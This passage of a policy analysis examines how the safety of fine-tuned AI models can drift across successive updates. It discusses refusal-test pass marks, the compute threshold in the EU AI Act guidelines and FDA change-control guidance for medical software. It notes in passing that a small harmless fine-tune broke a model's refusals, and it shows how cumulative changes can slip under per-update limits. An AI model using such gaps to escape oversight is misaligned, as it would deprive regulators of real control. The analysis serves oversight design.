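Even a fixed pass mark becomes less reliable if the company can test many candidates. A model that complies with 7.1% of dangerous requests has about a 3.5% chance of passing the 500-response test by luck. If the company trains and tests ten such models, there is a 30% chance that at least one will pass. The company should therefore confirm any pass on fresh prompts before making the model the new reference.

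The pass mark also protects only what the tests measure. For everything else, the company can keep the first original and continue to measure divergence from it, even after it stops using that number as a limit. A large value would help the evaluators decide what to examine, but it would not be a reason to reject the model.

### European rules on modified models

Regulators face the same choice of reference. The EU's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model to document the model and publish a summary of its training data, among other things. The law does not specify when a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the provider of the resulting model. The European Commission (2025) addressed this in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

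In principle, the modifier becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The Commission's practical indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

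The European Commission's threshold, a third of the original model's training compute, is a poor indicator of lost safety. The Commission estimates compute by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 7.2 × 10²³ operations, which puts the threshold at 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning the model on 100 examples of 500 tokens each takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, a hundred million times less than the threshold. Yet Guo, Chen and colleagues found that 100 harmless examples were enough to break the refusals of a model of this size. However, the Commission chose the threshold to decide who has to document a model, and a duty triggered by every small fine-tuning would be a heavy burden. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold.

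The guidelines' section on modifiers does not address cumulative change. Suppose ten companies fine-tune a model one after another, each using a tenth of the original's training compute. Together they have matched the original's training compute, but none has passed the one-third threshold. The section does not specify whether the tenth company should count the compute used by the other nine, or whether "the original model" is the first in the chain or the tenth company's immediate parent. If it is the parent, and the parent's compute includes all the training that went into its weights, the threshold rises with each modification. By the tenth, it would be 63% of the first model's compute.

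The Commission applies a different rule to a provider's own updates. It treats all development after the start of the main pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a company that fine-tunes its own model every month for three years still has one model. If that model has systemic risk, the company must keep assessing the risk throughout, and the Commission suggests more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. This rule avoids having to decide when small changes add up to a new model, but in the lifecycle section the Commission doesn't specify an earlier version to compare against or limit the total change. A company could carefully assess each version against the one before it and still miss a slow decline in safety.

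The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

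### American rules on medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with successive software changes for much longer, though only in medical devices. Before selling many kinds of device, a manufacturer must submit a 510(k), a notification that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. It must submit another for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how to judge whether a software change requires a new submission, and the FDA still lists it as final guidance.

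For a device cleared in this way, the FDA asks the manufacturer to compare each modified version with the most recently cleared version, however many smaller changes came in between. If the cumulative effect of those changes crosses the threshold, the manufacturer should submit a new 510(k), even if no single change would have required one. This is a direct comparison with a fixed reference, which changes only after a formal review. When several changes happen at once, the manufacturer should assess them separately and together. A new submission should also describe the relevant smaller changes made since the last clearance, so that reviewers can see how the device reached its current version.

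Several other details resemble the procedure above:

- A change that only restores the device to its last cleared specification probably needs no new submission, just as a rollback uses no budget.
- A change that makes the device significantly safer does need one, because the threshold covers effects in both directions. A limit on divergence also treats improvement and damage alike.
- Passing routine tests does not excuse the manufacturer from submitting if its risk assessment found that the change could have a significant effect.

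The weakness is again that each clearance makes the new version the reference for later changes, so a device can end up far from the original after several clearances. Whether that is dangerous depends on how strict each review is. The guidance is not binding and has no numerical threshold, so manufacturers have to judge for themselves when the cumulative effect is significant.

Frequent retraining would be slow if every significant change needed its own application to the FDA. In August 2025, the FDA therefore finalised guidance for AI-enabled devices, the *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. A manufacturer can include a plan for future changes in its application, according to Brown and Szewczyk's (2025) summary for the law firm Ballard Spahr. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new application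 for each, though other changes may still require one.

This arrangement is attractive for a model that its developer expects to fine-tune many times, because the developer and the regulator agree on the limits before anyone has a finished model to defend. But a plan that only capped each update would have the same weakness as any per-update limit, so it would also need a cap on the total change from the authorised version, with tests whose pass marks stay fixed throughout the plan.
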